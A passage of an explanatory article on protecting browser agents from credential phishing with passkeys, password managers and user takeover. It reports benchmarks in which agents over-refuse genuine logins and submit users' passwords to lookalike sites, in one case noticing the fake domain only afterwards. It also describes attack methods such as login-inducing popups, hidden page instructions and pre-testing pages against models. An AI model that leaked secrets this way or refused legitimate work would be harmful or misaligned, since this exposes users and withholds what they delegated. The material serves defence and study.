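# Passkeys, password managers and user takeover as defences against credential phishing of browser agents

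## What is credential phishing, and what changes when an agent does the browsing?

Credential phishing means tricking a person, or software acting for a person, into giving login secrets to someone other than the real service. The secrets are usually passwords and the short codes that many sites send to a phone. The attacker usually sets up a page on their domain that resembles the sign-in page of a bank, an email provider or an employer. The victim follows a link to that page and types the password, which the attacker then uses on the real site.

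The victim of credential phishing used to be a person, but it can now be a browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task, such as paying a bill or clearing an inbox. Many of these tasks need a login. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CredLeakBench*, a test of how agents handle phishing emails, that a user who delegates such a task also delegates the security decision of whether a site is entitled to the user's credentials.

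Three controls take this decision away from the agent. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, and the private key signs only for the site that registered it. A password manager fills in each stored password only on pages whose address matches the address saved with it, a rule known as domain matching. In a takeover, the agent pauses at the login and the user types the secret.

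### One login from start to finish

Suppose a customer wants to check a balance at https://bank.example, using a password and a code that the bank texts to them. Secrets can leak at nearly every stage of this process.

1. The browser opens an address. The address came from somewhere: a bookmark, a search result, a link in an email. If it came from an attacker, everything that follows happens on the attacker's page. The browser does check the server's certificate, but a certificate only ties the server to the domain in the address bar. A lookalike site can hold a perfectly valid certificate for its own domain.

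2. The page displays a login form. The page's code also names the address that will receive whatever the visitor enters. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, gives a bare example, a form with one password field and one destination; on submission the browser sends the password to that destination. Whoever wrote the page chose it. Scripts running on the page can read the field as well, so an attacker who has slipped a script into the genuine page can collect the password there.

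3. The customer types the password and submits it. A password is a bearer secret, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it. The bank can check that the password is correct. It cannot tell from the password who sent it.

4. The bank sends the one-time code, and the customer types that too. This defeats an attacker who collected the password last week. It does not defeat a relay attack, in which the fake site passes what it receives to the genuine site at once. The attacker's software enters the password at the real bank, the bank texts the code to the customer, the fake page displays a box for it, and the software forwards what the customer types. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the login rules of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives such codes at most ten minutes and a single use. Neither limit helps much here. A relay can finish well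 inside ten minutes, and the single use is the attacker's.

5. The bank accepts the login and returns a session cookie, a token that the browser stores and presents with each later request. The web's basic protocol keeps almost no memory from one request to the next, and cookies, as Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, explains, let a server maintain a session on top of it. The cookie is normally a bearer secret too. In a relay attack the bank hands it to the attacker's software, because that is what logged in. A thief may also get hold of the cookie after an entirely genuine login, which is a separate problem.

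### How browsers tell sites apart

A browser identifies a site by its origin, which is the scheme (http or https), host and port of its address, and not by its logo or layout. Under Barth's definition, two origins are the same only if all three parts match. So http://example.com and https://example.com are different origins, as are example.com and www.example.com. Pages that differ only in the path after the host share an origin.

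Lookalike sites exploit the fact that people and language models don't compare addresses this exactly when they read. The tricks Ahmed and colleagues built into their test are a fair sample. Some fake addresses have one wrong character, the right name with a different ending, or letters that resemble the right ones. Others are just a numerical address, or put the service's name in front of an unrelated domain. For example, bank.example.login-check.example belongs to whoever owns login-check.example. All of these are different origins from the real bank's, so software that compares the strings will detect the difference every time.

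The same catalogue includes pages that appear behind a certificate warning. Such a page can have exactly the right address even though the server is an impostor, so an exact address match is only as reliable as the certificate check.

The address bar therefore shows the evidence that would expose most lookalike sites, but the user or agent still has to check it and draw the right conclusion. The agents in CredLeakBench received the displayed address along with each page, and all seven models leaked account information anyway.

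### What an agent adds

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoginTrap*, describe the loop that web agents share. The agent observes the page, as text or page structure, as a screenshot, or as both. It picks an action such as a click or some typing, the browser performs it, and the new state of the page becomes the next observation. They write the choice of action at step t as

aₜ = Π(sₜ, T, B, Hₜ)

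where Π is the agent with its underlying model, sₜ the observed page, T the user's task, B the background information the user supplied, and Hₜ the history so far. An attacker who controls the page controls sₜ. If the password is part of B, the attack consists of finding a page that makes the agent type some of B into the attacker's form.

The formula also shows why prompt injection is possible. Prompt injection is text in a page, email or file that an agent treats as an instruction. The model receives both the user's request and the page's text as input and has to work out which carries authority. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is Anthropic's help page for a browser extension that lets its Claude models operate websites. It gives the example of a harmless-looking to-do list that contains invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and share them in the document.

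Ahmed and colleagues stress that an attacker can phish an agent without telling it to drop its safeguards or abandon the user's goal. The attacker only has to misrepresent who will receive the information. For example, an email requests account verification and links to a page that looks like the real service. An agent trying to complete the task fills in the form, and then perhaps a second form asking for further personal details.

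LoginTrap falls between the two. The attacker clones an ordinary web page and adds a popup saying that signing in is required to continue. The popup leads to a login page that the attacker also controls, with a description that matches the cloned page's subject. The popup itself contains no request for a secret, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's task or which model is running. Guo and colleagues argue that this exposes an earlier decision than those password research usually studies. Work on password managers and autofill mostly starts with a login form already on the screen. An agent must first decide whether its task requires a login at all, and a page can influence that decision before any question about the address arises. A person who only wanted to read a product's specifications might well close the popup or give up, while an agent may treat signing in as the next step.

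Users also delegate tasks so that they can stop watching, so there may be no human to notice the small oddities that sometimes save a person from phishing, such as a strange address or a login page where none had appeared before.

### Who holds the password

Products and developer tools currently handle an agent's logins in three ways, and the differences matter more than they may seem to at first.

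The agent can hold the password itself. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, documentation for developers who want Claude to operate a desktop, tells them to put the username and password in the prompt, inside labelled tags, if the model needs to log in. It adds that using applications that require a login raises the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection. In the notation above, the password is then in B for the rest of the task, so any page the agent visits later could be used to steal it, even one unrelated to the account.

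Other software can fill in the password instead, as the password manager 1Password can do for Claude. The agent describes the login it needs, and the user approves the request in 1Password's own app. 1Password's browser extension then fills in the form, but only if the page matches a website saved with the login. The password never enters B, and the agent does not read the page while the form is being filled in. The agent learns the saved item's title, username and websites, and afterwards whether the attempt succeeded.

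The user can also type the credentials. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes an OpenAI agent that works in a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer instead of the user's device. At a login, the agent pauses and the user enters the credentials in a form that passes them directly to that browser without exposing them to the model. According to OpenAI, a second model first checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a more local version, in which ChatGPT and the user see the same page and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in.

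Hiding a secret from the model does not by itself keep it from a fake site. A person can still type a password that the model never sees into an attacker's form. Protection against phishing depends on who or what decides where the password goes. The model decides when it holds the password, while 1Password relies on a comparison of addresses and the user's approval before filling it. In a takeover, protection depends mainly on the person spotting a fake site.

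### What NIST means by phishing resistance

Standards bodies were dealing with phishing of human users long before agents existed. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the final text of NIST Special Publication 800-63B-4, defines phishing resistance in section 3.2.5 as a property of the login protocol. The protocol must prevent login secrets, and any valid output derived from them, from reaching an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (whoever is trying to log in). This applies however the claimant reached the fake site, whether through an email or a poisoned search result.

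The guidelines recognise two ways to meet the definition, both of them cryptographic.

Verifier name binding ties the login response to the site name that the browser has authenticated. That name may be the full hostname or a parent domain at least one level below a public suffix, an ending such as .com under which unrelated parties register names. The guidelines cite WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, as their example. WebAuthn chooses the key based on the authenticated domain name, which is different on a lookalike site.

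Channel binding ties the login response to one particular encrypted connection. The claimant's key signs the response together with an identifier for that connection, and the genuine site checks that the identifier matches its own connection. A relay involves two connections, one from the victim to the impostor and another from the impostor to the bank. The login fails because the signature covers the identifier of the first connection, while the bank expects that of the second. The smart cards that US federal employees carry work this way.

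Temoshok and colleagues rank channel binding as more secure than name binding, because only channel binding protects against an impostor who has obtained a certificate in the genuine site's name. Both methods still meet the definition.

Credentials typed by hand are not phishing-resistant. A six-digit code doesn't record which page it was typed on, so an impostor can pass it to the genuine site, which will accept it. NIST does not consider passwords, printed backup codes, codes sent to a phone or codes from an authenticator app phishing-resistant.

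These guidelines are about people, and the glossary says that "subject" means a natural person. The definition of phishing resistance still carries over to agents fairly easily, because a protocol that does not rely on a person's vigilance does not rely on a model's either. The guidelines fit agents less well where they exclude cases in which an account holder willingly discloses a secret, since a user who pastes a password into an agent's prompt has arguably done that.

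NIST's category classifies types of login, regardless of how software handles them, so a password that a manager fills is no more phishing-resistant in NIST's sense than one that a person types. The guidelines do require sites to allow password managers, noting that people who use them tend to choose stronger passwords. Comparing passkeys, password managers and takeover requires a different test that applies to all three.

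### Impossible, or only less likely

A workable test of a control is to assume that the lookalike site fools both the agent and the user. The agent tries to log in there, and the user will type, click or approve whatever seems to help. If the attack still fails, under explicit assumptions, the control makes that attack impossible; otherwise, it only makes the attack less likely.

Detectors only make credential phishing less likely, however good they become. Anthropic reports that its safeguards hold prompt injection to a success rate below 0.08% in internal tests of Claude Opus 4.8, but warns that the risk is not zero. That is a useful reduction, but an attack still succeeds if the classifiers miss it and the model acts on it, and an attacker can try many times. The same limit applies to the model that checks login pages for OpenAI's cloud browser.

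A product can be called phishing-resistant only with respect to a particular attack. NIST's *Phishing Resistance*, a plain-language explainer, cautions that phishing-resistant logins address the theft and reuse of login secrets, but not phishing meant to collect other personal information or install malware.

No control works unconditionally, so a claim that an attack is "impossible" needs to list its assumptions. Name binding, for example, assumes that nobody has obtained a false certificate for the bank. 1Password publishes a list of accepted risks, which covers an attacker who already runs code on the user's Mac, a compromised Claude app, scripts on the site that receives the password, and anything the agent does after signing in. Readers can then judge how likely each failure is. Such a list cannot include the assumption that the user will check the address before approving, because the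 test already supposes that the user is fooled.

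## How often do agents give credentials to phishing sites when only their judgement stands in the way?

In 2026, several research groups measured how often an agent that holds a user's secrets gives them to a fake site. In one test, fewer than 10% of credential phishing attempts worked. In another, one model gave up secrets in more than 90% of sessions. Much of the variation in results comes from how each group built its fake pages.

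### Leaking less by doing less

CredLeakBench is the most informative of these tests because it pairs phishing cases with genuine ones. An agent that refused every login would get a perfect score on a test made only of phishing sites.

Ahmed and colleagues invented 15 services, including banks and health portals, and filled a "vault" with synthetic passwords, identity records and financial details for the agents to use. Each fake page carried one of eight cues. Six were the address tricks and the certificate warning described earlier. The other two were branding that didn't match the host and an unencrypted connection to the correct host.

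In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to sign in. Half of the 512 links are fake. In the autonomous setting, the agent sorts an inbox and the user doesn't mention signing in. The inbox contains unrelated emails and one message that is either a phishing lure or a genuine notice, with 128 cases of each.

The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which any value from the vault reached the fake site, going by what the agent actually submitted and not by its own account. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine cases in which the agent submitted no form. Averaged over three runs, in per cent:

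| Model | Directed: leaked | Directed: refused | Autonomous: leaked | Autonomous: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2 | 6.6 | 1.8 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9 | 9.4 | 20.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 45.3 |

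(The last three Llama figures are averages over the test's four request wordings.)

In the directed cases, Gemini 3.6 Flash showed some ability to tell sites apart, withholding the vault from about six in ten fake sites while turning away almost no genuine ones. In the autonomous cases, where nobody asks for a login, every model leaked less but also did less useful work. Opus 4.8 leaked in only 1.8% of autonomous phishing cases but failed to complete 88.3% of the genuine ones.

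Ahmed and colleagues combine the two rates into a balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − leak rate) + (1 − false-refusal rate)) / 2

An agent that never typed anything would score 50%. Opus 4.8 scores 81.1% in the directed setting but 54.9% in the autonomous one, where its very low leak rate is close to what an agent would get by doing nothing. GPT-5-mini leaks far more often in the autonomous setting but has the best score there, 71.1%.

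"Refusal" is a slightly harsh word for some of these cases. An assistant sorting an inbox might reasonably report a bill and leave the login to the user. The metric would count that as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what the user thought they were delegating.

The wording of the user's request also affects leakage. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check the link before signing in, directed leakage fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but refusals of genuine sites rose from zero to 46.9%. With the same request, Gemini 3.6 Flash's leakage fell from 56.2% to 18.8%, and it refused no genuine sites. Surprisingly, urgent requests produced less leakage than neutral ones in six of the seven models.

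### Giving the agent the real address

The directed rates in the table are averages over four conditions, two of which gave the agent some way to check the official domain. With no guidance and no reference address, Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 46.9% of phishing cases, compared with its average of 31.2%, and GPT-5-mini leaked them in 71.9%. General advice to act safely made little difference for most models.

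Agents did much better when they were given the official domain and told to compare it before entering anything. Five of the seven models leaked less and refused fewer genuine sites. Opus 4.8's leakage fell to 12.0%, and its refusals of genuine sites fell from 18.8% to zero. GPT-5-mini's leakage fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its refusals fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. Llama-3.1-8B hardly benefited, still leaking in 71.9% of cases and refusing more genuine sites than before.

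The trade-off between leakage and refusal is not inevitable, because an agent that has the right address can tell the genuine site from a phishing site. Without an address to compare against, it can only become more or less suspicious of every site, and more suspicion leads it to refuse more genuine logins. The services in CredLeakBench are fictional, so no model could have learned their addresses in training, and having the right address helps more than it would for a famous bank. A small employer's payroll portal is probably just as unfamiliar to a model as these fictional services.

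Results were more mixed in the autonomous setting, where Ahmed and colleagues tried a "vault policy" that listed the official domains and told the agent to release data only there. The policy was only text in the prompt, with no software enforcing it. GPT-5.6 Luna improved on both leaks and refusals. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its refusal rate rose from 31.2% to 87.5%.

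### The right host on the wrong connection

Agents failed most often when the address showed the service's correct hostname but began with http instead of https. Such a connection has no encryption and no certificate to prove who is at the other end, so someone who controls the network in between could read the password or serve a fake page under the genuine name. Ahmed and colleagues simulated this through the displayed address and did not intercept any traffic.

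In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 90.6% of these cases, compared with 9.4% for misspelled domains. The other six models leaked them in 81.2% to 93.8% of these cases. In the autonomous setting, Opus 4.8 leaked them in 12.5%. The paper also reports 51.6% for Opus 4.8, which is the average of the two settings.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to agents comparing only the hostname when they do check an address. The hostname matches, so they go ahead. Telling them to compare domains doesn't help, since the domain is correct. Comparing whole origins would lead them to reject the page, since the scheme differs. The leak rate is consistent with this explanation, as both Claude models leaked credentials in exactly 12.5% of cases when they had a tool for checking addresses, and this cue is one of eight, or 12.5% of the cases.

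Readers who care only about lookalike sites may want to leave this cue out. Without it, the directed leak rate drops from 31.2% to about 23% for Opus 4.8 and from 19.9% to about 10% for Sonnet 5.

### Getting the task done anyway

In a third setting, which Ahmed and colleagues call recovery, the phishing email concerns a task that really is pending, so refusing the link leaves the task undone. The agent can find the genuine address elsewhere, either as a full link in the vault or as a domain mentioned in an older email. It succeeds if it submits the right password to the genuine site and nothing to the fake one.

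Success rates ranged from 0% to 27.7% across models over 672 cases. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it leaked credentials in another 10.4% of cases and left the remaining 61.9% unfinished. Opus 4.8 neither leaked credentials nor recovered in any case. In the larger set of 768 cases, it flagged the request in 722 and ignored the message in the other 46.

Part of the difficulty was finding the real address. GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when the vault held the full link and in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. It recovered in 54.2% of cases when the user's tone was urgent and in none when the tone was cautious, though a cautious user may well have wanted it to stop. Software that blocks the fake page would prevent the leaks here, but it would not by itself get the agent to the real page.

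### Pages that create the need for a login

In the directed cases, the user wants to sign in. Guo and colleagues used the popup attack described earlier to test whether a page can get an agent to log in when its task doesn't require it. To write each popup, a model summarises the cloned page and invents a harmless task that doesn't involve logging in. It then drafts reasons why a visitor would need an account. Two more model instances judge each draft, one of which is reminded to avoid suspicious instructions. If both predict that an agent would click the login button, the draft is used in the attack. Otherwise, the first model rewrites it and the new draft is judged again.

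In one study, agents using GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted 1,175 ordinary tasks on clones of 80 real pages for travel, shopping and similar services. On average, the agents clicked through to the fake login in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive data there in 86%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most likely to complete the login once they had accepted that it was needed. The other two more often left the form incomplete or returned to the original task, which protected the user, but they showed no sign of having recognised the attack.

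Success varied somewhat with the agent software. With GPT-4o, it ranged from 68% to 89% across three frameworks and averaged 79%. Guo and colleagues also tried defences in the task instruction, the agent's system prompt and a supervisor that reviews actions. These reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. The study did not include genuine logins, so it cannot show how often the defences would make agents refuse legitimate work.

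Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, tested a broader set of lures, which they call AgentBait, including fake official notices, prizes and extra steps at the end of a form. Across five open-source frameworks running GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time. Requests for the most sensitive data, such as identity and bank card numbers, succeeded least often, at 56.4%.

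The Supervisor defence uses a second model to compare each planned action with the user's task and known facts before the browser carries it out. It cut attack success by 78.1% on average, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. But the check is still a judgement about meaning. In a sample of 100 tasks, each of the seven models tested as the checker let through about one attack in six, and GPT-5 did no better than a model with 8 billion parameters.

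Attackers don't need elaborate deception. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes attacks on twelve recent models that used plain sites with no injected instructions or hidden text. These sites could get agents to reveal sensitive data even when the prompt explicitly told the agent not to share it.

### Agents that suspect the site and submit anyway

*I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that better recognition of scams would solve the problem. In its benchmark, Scammer4U, four models visited 91 scam sites with a user's personal profile. With no privacy guidance, the models gave away critical data, such as a social security number, card details or a password, in 54.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 93.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) of sessions.

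Prompting agents to stop before each submission and ask themselves whether the site was safe reduced the pooled leak rate from 72.7% to 49.4%. Even with that prompt, agents that voiced suspicion still leaked credentials in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for those that voiced none. A monitor that relies on agents voicing suspicion would therefore miss many cases and catch others too late.

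Agents sometimes give away credentials because they apply what they know about phishing too late. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, followed a link in an email, fetched the user's real password and submitted it to a fake Microsoft login page. It pointed out that the domain was a lookalike only after submitting the password.

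Meller also reports the most encouraging result for written guidance. A document of about 1,200 words, which tells the agent to read a domain from right to left before visiting it, reduced critical failures from 287 to 10 across three runs of 30 scenarios. These failures included forwarding passwords by email as well as falling for phishing. The result may differ from Scammer4U's because the advice was more specific, the models were different, or the scenarios were few and built by 1Password, which also wrote the document. 1Password has a commercial interest in the subject, though Meller says the guidance does not make agents safe enough for sign-in. The published scores also omit how often agents refused genuine logins, which cautious instructions made more common in CredLeakBench.

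### Do newer models do better?

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites, 47 of which involved credential phishing, and on 53 legitimate sites. The models fell for 4% to 10% of the credential phishing scams and completed 94% to 100% of the legitimate tasks. When the user's instruction contained a password, code or recovery phrase, the agents never submitted it to a scam site, but they did worse with payments.

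GPT-5.6 Luna fell for 6% of the credential phishing in ScamWorld but leaked credentials in 49.9% of the directed phishing cases in CredLeakBench. Progress between models cannot explain this gap, because both results come from the same model. The figures above therefore don't establish that newer models have largely escaped the trade-off between leaking and refusing.

The fake pages can explain much of the gap between the ScamWorld and CredLeakBench results. Wu, Liu and colleagues made sure that every scam in ScamWorld displayed a visible warning sign before the agent's last step, because they wanted to test how agents respond to evidence they can see. Most fake pages in CredLeakBench differ from the genuine page only in the address. Agents seem to judge pages mainly by their content. Only 3.2% of the ScamWorld responses that flagged a scam cited the address alone, and hiding the address changed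 the results by about two percentage points. An agent that judges content well but addresses badly would do well on ScamWorld and poorly on CredLeakBench. The two tests also differ in their tasks and in what the agent sees, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the fake pages. CredLeakBench is more relevant to lookalike logins, because a competent phisher copies the genuine page.

Most of the ScamWorld models are also the small, fast versions in their model families, and none of these studies tests the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026. Those models may well be better at checking addresses, but how much better is an open question.

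Even a low average could understate the risk, because an attacker doesn't pick pages at random. Of the 363 scam sites in ScamWorld, counting all types of fraud, 186 deceived no model and 13 deceived all six. An attacker who can run the same models beforehand can keep only the pages that work, much as the popup generator in LoginTrap discards weak drafts. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, each of the 80 pages obtained sensitive data from every model at least once within nine attempts.

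### When the agent cannot read the secret

The agents in CredLeakBench and LoginTrap held the secrets as readable text, and neither study tested domain matching by a password manager. Their leak rates therefore apply to agents without this protection and don't measure how much it would reduce leaks.

The closest experiment concerns API keys, the secrets that programs use to access one another's services. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an agent's code sends a request to GitHub without a key, and a separate vault authenticates it for the origin declared in advance. The request succeeded, and searches of 20 environment variables and 12 likely file locations in the agent's sandbox found no key. All 16 of the experiment's checks came out as expected. An agent can evidently use a secret that it cannot read. However, API requests don't pass through login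 forms, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a lookalike page persuades an agent to request a password.

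## Why does a passkey not work on a lookalike site?

Typing a password into a fake page gives it to the attacker, but a passkey login does not require anyone to type a secret. The site sends a random number, the software that holds the passkey signs it with a private key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. A lookalike site cannot get that signature, because the browser and the software holding the key each compare domain names first. They do this even if the user or the agent believes the page is real.

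The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, sets out the exchange in *Web Authentication* (2026). This is the third version of WebAuthn, called Level 3, and it became a full W3C Recommendation on 25 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, it replaces Level 2, from April 2021, and ratifies passkey behaviour that browsers have shipped since 2024.

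The standard calls the site the relying party and calls the device or software that holds the private key the authenticator. Each passkey belongs to one relying party ID (RP ID), which is a domain name without the scheme and port that an origin includes. By default, the RP ID is the domain of the page that creates the passkey, but the site can choose a broader one. In W3C's example, a page at https://login.example.com:1337 may use login.example.com or example.com as its RP ID, but not com or m.login.example.com.

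### Creating a passkey

Suppose the customer from the earlier example signs in to https://bank.example with a password and chooses to add a passkey.

1. The bank's server sends the page a challenge, which is a fresh random number. It also sends the RP ID bank.example, an identifier for the account and a list of signature algorithms it accepts.

2. A script on the page hands these to the browser by calling a function named navigator.credentials.create(). The browser knows which domain the page came from. It checks that the RP ID is either that domain or a permitted parent of it, and returns an error if not.

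3. The browser writes a short record called the client data, which contains the type of operation, the challenge and the page's full origin. It computes the SHA-256 hash of this record, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes, and gives the hash to the authenticator.

4. The customer approves, and the authenticator generates a new key pair. It stores the private key together with the RP ID.

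5. The authenticator returns the public key, and the page forwards it to the server with the client data. The server checks the challenge, the origin and the RP ID, then saves the public key in the customer's account.

The page's script never gets the private key, so an agent reading the page cannot get it there either.

### Logging in

The next login repeats much of this, with a signature at the end.

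1. The server sends a new challenge.

2. The page calls navigator.credentials.get(), and the browser checks the requested RP ID against the page's domain again.

3. The browser writes new client data, including the page's origin, and sends its hash to the authenticator along with the RP ID.

4. The authenticator sets aside every passkey whose RP ID does not exactly equal the requested one. If none is left, it returns an error.

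5. The customer approves, and the authenticator computes

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where ‖ means that the two pieces are joined end to end. The authenticator data starts with the 32-byte hash of the RP ID. One byte of flags and a four-byte counter follow.

6. The server confirms that the passkey belongs to the account, that the challenge is the one it just issued, that the origin is one it expects and that the RP ID hash is the hash of bank.example. It then verifies the signature with the stored public key.

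The authenticator receives only a hash of the client data, so it can check the RP ID but not the origin. The server reads the client data and checks the origin. The signature covers both values, so altering either one in transit invalidates it.

Some fake pages cannot start this exchange, because browsers offer WebAuthn only to pages loaded over a secure connection without errors, and they reject numerical addresses. This prevents passkey sign-in on pages with any of three of the eight cues in CredLeakBench: a numerical address, a certificate warning, or an unencrypted connection to the correct host, which was the cue agents handled worst.

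### Three attempts by a fake bank

Suppose an attacker copies the bank's login page to https://bank.example.login-check.example, with a valid certificate for that name, and the page fools both the customer and the agent.

The attacker's page first requests a login with the RP ID bank.example. The browser compares this with the page's own domain, which begins with bank.example. The RP ID has to match the end of the domain, though, and this one ends in login-check.example. Sites can let other domains use their passkeys, so the browser may also fetch the bank's list of such domains from bank.example itself. The fake domain is not on the list. The browser returns a security error without contacting the authenticator.

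The page then requests a passkey for its own RP ID, login-check.example. The browser allows this because the page belongs to that domain. The authenticator finds no passkeys stored under login-check.example and returns an error. Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind passkeys* (2025), an explainer from a security firm, gives the example of a passkey for bank.com, which fake-bank.com cannot use. The attacker could persuade the customer to create a new passkey on the fake site, but would gain only a public key that is not registered with the bank.

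Finally, the attacker tries a relay. The attacker's software starts a login at the real bank, receives a fresh random challenge and passes it through the fake page to the customer's browser. The challenge is genuine, but the fake page still has to specify an RP ID. The browser rejects the request if the page specifies the bank's RP ID, and the authenticator has no passkey to sign with if the page specifies its own.

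Even if a customer had created a passkey on the fake site, it would not help the attacker much. The authenticator would sign the bank's challenge with a key that is not registered to any account at the bank, and the RP ID hash and origin would also be wrong.

*Cryptographic origin binding* (2026), an article from WorkOS, which sells login software, works through a similar example. In its account, the relay fails when the real server detects the wrong origin. Under W3C's rules, it fails earlier, because the customer's real passkey never signs anything. The server's origin check is a second barrier that matters when an attacker's page gets past the first.

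### The same relay against a password and a code

If the customer logs in with a password and a texted code instead, the same fake page succeeds through the relay described at the start. The attacker's software forwards both secrets to https://bank.example and receives the session cookie. The bank can't check the origin, because neither secret contains information about the page where the customer typed it. Attackers don't have to write this software, since toolkits such as Evilginx and Tycoon 2FA, both named by WorkOS, relay the second factor automatically.

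It makes little difference to the attacker whether a person or an agent does the typing. An agent that can read the user's messages might supply the code without involving the user.

### When the assumptions fail

A passkey makes phishing through a lookalike site impossible, even if the page fools everyone, provided that the browser and authenticator are uncompromised and the connection is secure. The server must also check the origin, and no attacker may control a page within the passkey's scope. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that break the assumptions about the browser and the authenticator.

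The authenticator has no access to the page and relies on the browser for the RP ID and the hash of the client data, so a browser that misreports them can obtain a valid signature for one site while showing the user another. WorkOS points out that USB security keys without a display depend entirely on the browser to show which site is making the request.

SquareX, a browser security company, demonstrated a related attack at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025. *Passkeys Pwned* describes a malicious extension or script that replaces the browser's two passkey functions with the attacker's code. When the user creates a passkey on the genuine site, that code generates a key pair for the attacker and registers it in place of the user's. The attacker can then log in from elsewhere without the user's device or fingerprint.

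Biometric Update's *Passkey defenders push back on cybersecurity vulnerability claims* explains that the attacker creates and controls the key pair in this attack, so nothing leaves the user's authenticator. SquareX therefore overstates the result when it presents it as proof that stealing passkeys is as trivial as stealing other credentials. The version the article describes also requires the user to have installed a malicious extension.

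Security Boulevard's *Recap of Our Passkeys Pwned Talk at DEF CON* (2025), a repost of SquareX's own account, notes that the same technique also works without an extension, on any site where an attacker can inject a script, for instance through a compromised third-party component. In that case the browser is sound, but the attacker controls the genuine page. A passkey's protection therefore requires both an uncompromised browser and a genuine page free of hostile code. Neither the extension attack nor the script attack involves a lookalike site.

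The attacks on the authenticator are more serious for anyone whose computer already has malware on it. In *Pass the Passkey*, Olshtein (2026) tested the passkeys that Google synchronises between devices, using Chrome on Windows. Google does the signing in an isolated cloud service, which accepts requests signed by a key on the user's computer. In the simplest attack, malware without administrator rights used that key to request signatures, and the attacker logged in to the victim's accounts without any prompt appearing.

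In the most damaging attack, the malware made Chrome enrol the computer again and copied a master key from Chrome's memory during enrolment. With that key, the attacker could decrypt all of the victim's synced passkeys, including any created later. Olshtein reports that Google has no way to replace the master key. A copied private key works for whoever holds it, because their software can write client data containing the origin the bank expects and then sign it. These attacks were research demonstrations, though, and a fake login page alone would not put the required malware on the victim's computer.

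Servers sometimes skip checks that the standard requires. Olshtein found that eBay asked for proof that the user had unlocked the authenticator, but did not validate the flag that records the unlock. eBay has since fixed this. Neither Olshtein nor WorkOS names a site that skipped the separate origin check.

The server's origin check protects against attackers who control a page inside the passkey's scope. Suppose an attacker takes over a forgotten page at https://old-offer.bank.example. The browser will allow that page to use the RP ID bank.example, and the authenticator will sign. The server will reject the login if it accepts only https://bank.example, but the attacker gets in if it accepts any address ending in bank.example. WorkOS tells developers to compare complete origins against a fixed list. It also warns that skipping the check would make phishing possible again, which seems too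 strong for a page on an unrelated domain, since the browser would still refuse to request the bank's passkey.

The lists of related domains carry a similar risk. They let a company use one passkey on both example.com and example.co.uk, for instance, and W3C requires browsers that support the feature to allow at least five different names. An attacker cannot add a domain to the bank's list, but the bank might list a domain and later let its registration lapse. Whoever registered it next would pass the browser's check, and probably the server's too, because the server has to accept the listed origins for the feature to work. WorkOS cites no real attack through either a subdomain or a related domain.

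An attacker with a false certificate for bank.example and a way to redirect the customer's traffic could serve a fake page at the correct origin. Every comparison of names would succeed, and the attacker could relay the login to the real site. For this reason, NIST ranks channel binding, which ties a login to one encrypted connection, above WebAuthn's method, but it does not cite a passkey login that failed this way. Levels 1 and 2 of WebAuthn had an optional field that could provide this binding. W3C keeps the field's name reserved in Level 3 but does not expect anyone to use it.

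### Using a phone's passkey on another computer

A passkey on a phone can also sign a login on a nearby computer. The computer shows a QR code, the user scans it with the phone, and the phone sends back the signature. WorkOS writes that attackers have demonstrated spoofed QR codes that trick users into signing for the wrong party, but it doesn't identify any incident.

In such an attack, unlike the three attempts above, the attacker would open the real bank's login page in their own browser, ask to sign in with a phone, and copy the resulting QR code onto the fake page. Comparing names cannot stop this, because the attacker's browser is at bank.example and its RP ID and origin are both correct.

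In cross-device login, a check that the two devices are close together can stop a remote attacker. W3C describes the method as combining data transport with a proximity mechanism, so an attacker in another city should fail unless the check is faulty or the attacker has a device near the victim. Cross-device login depends on this check as well as on the other assumptions. WorkOS's single sentence is weak evidence that anyone has defeated the check.

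### Asking for the password instead

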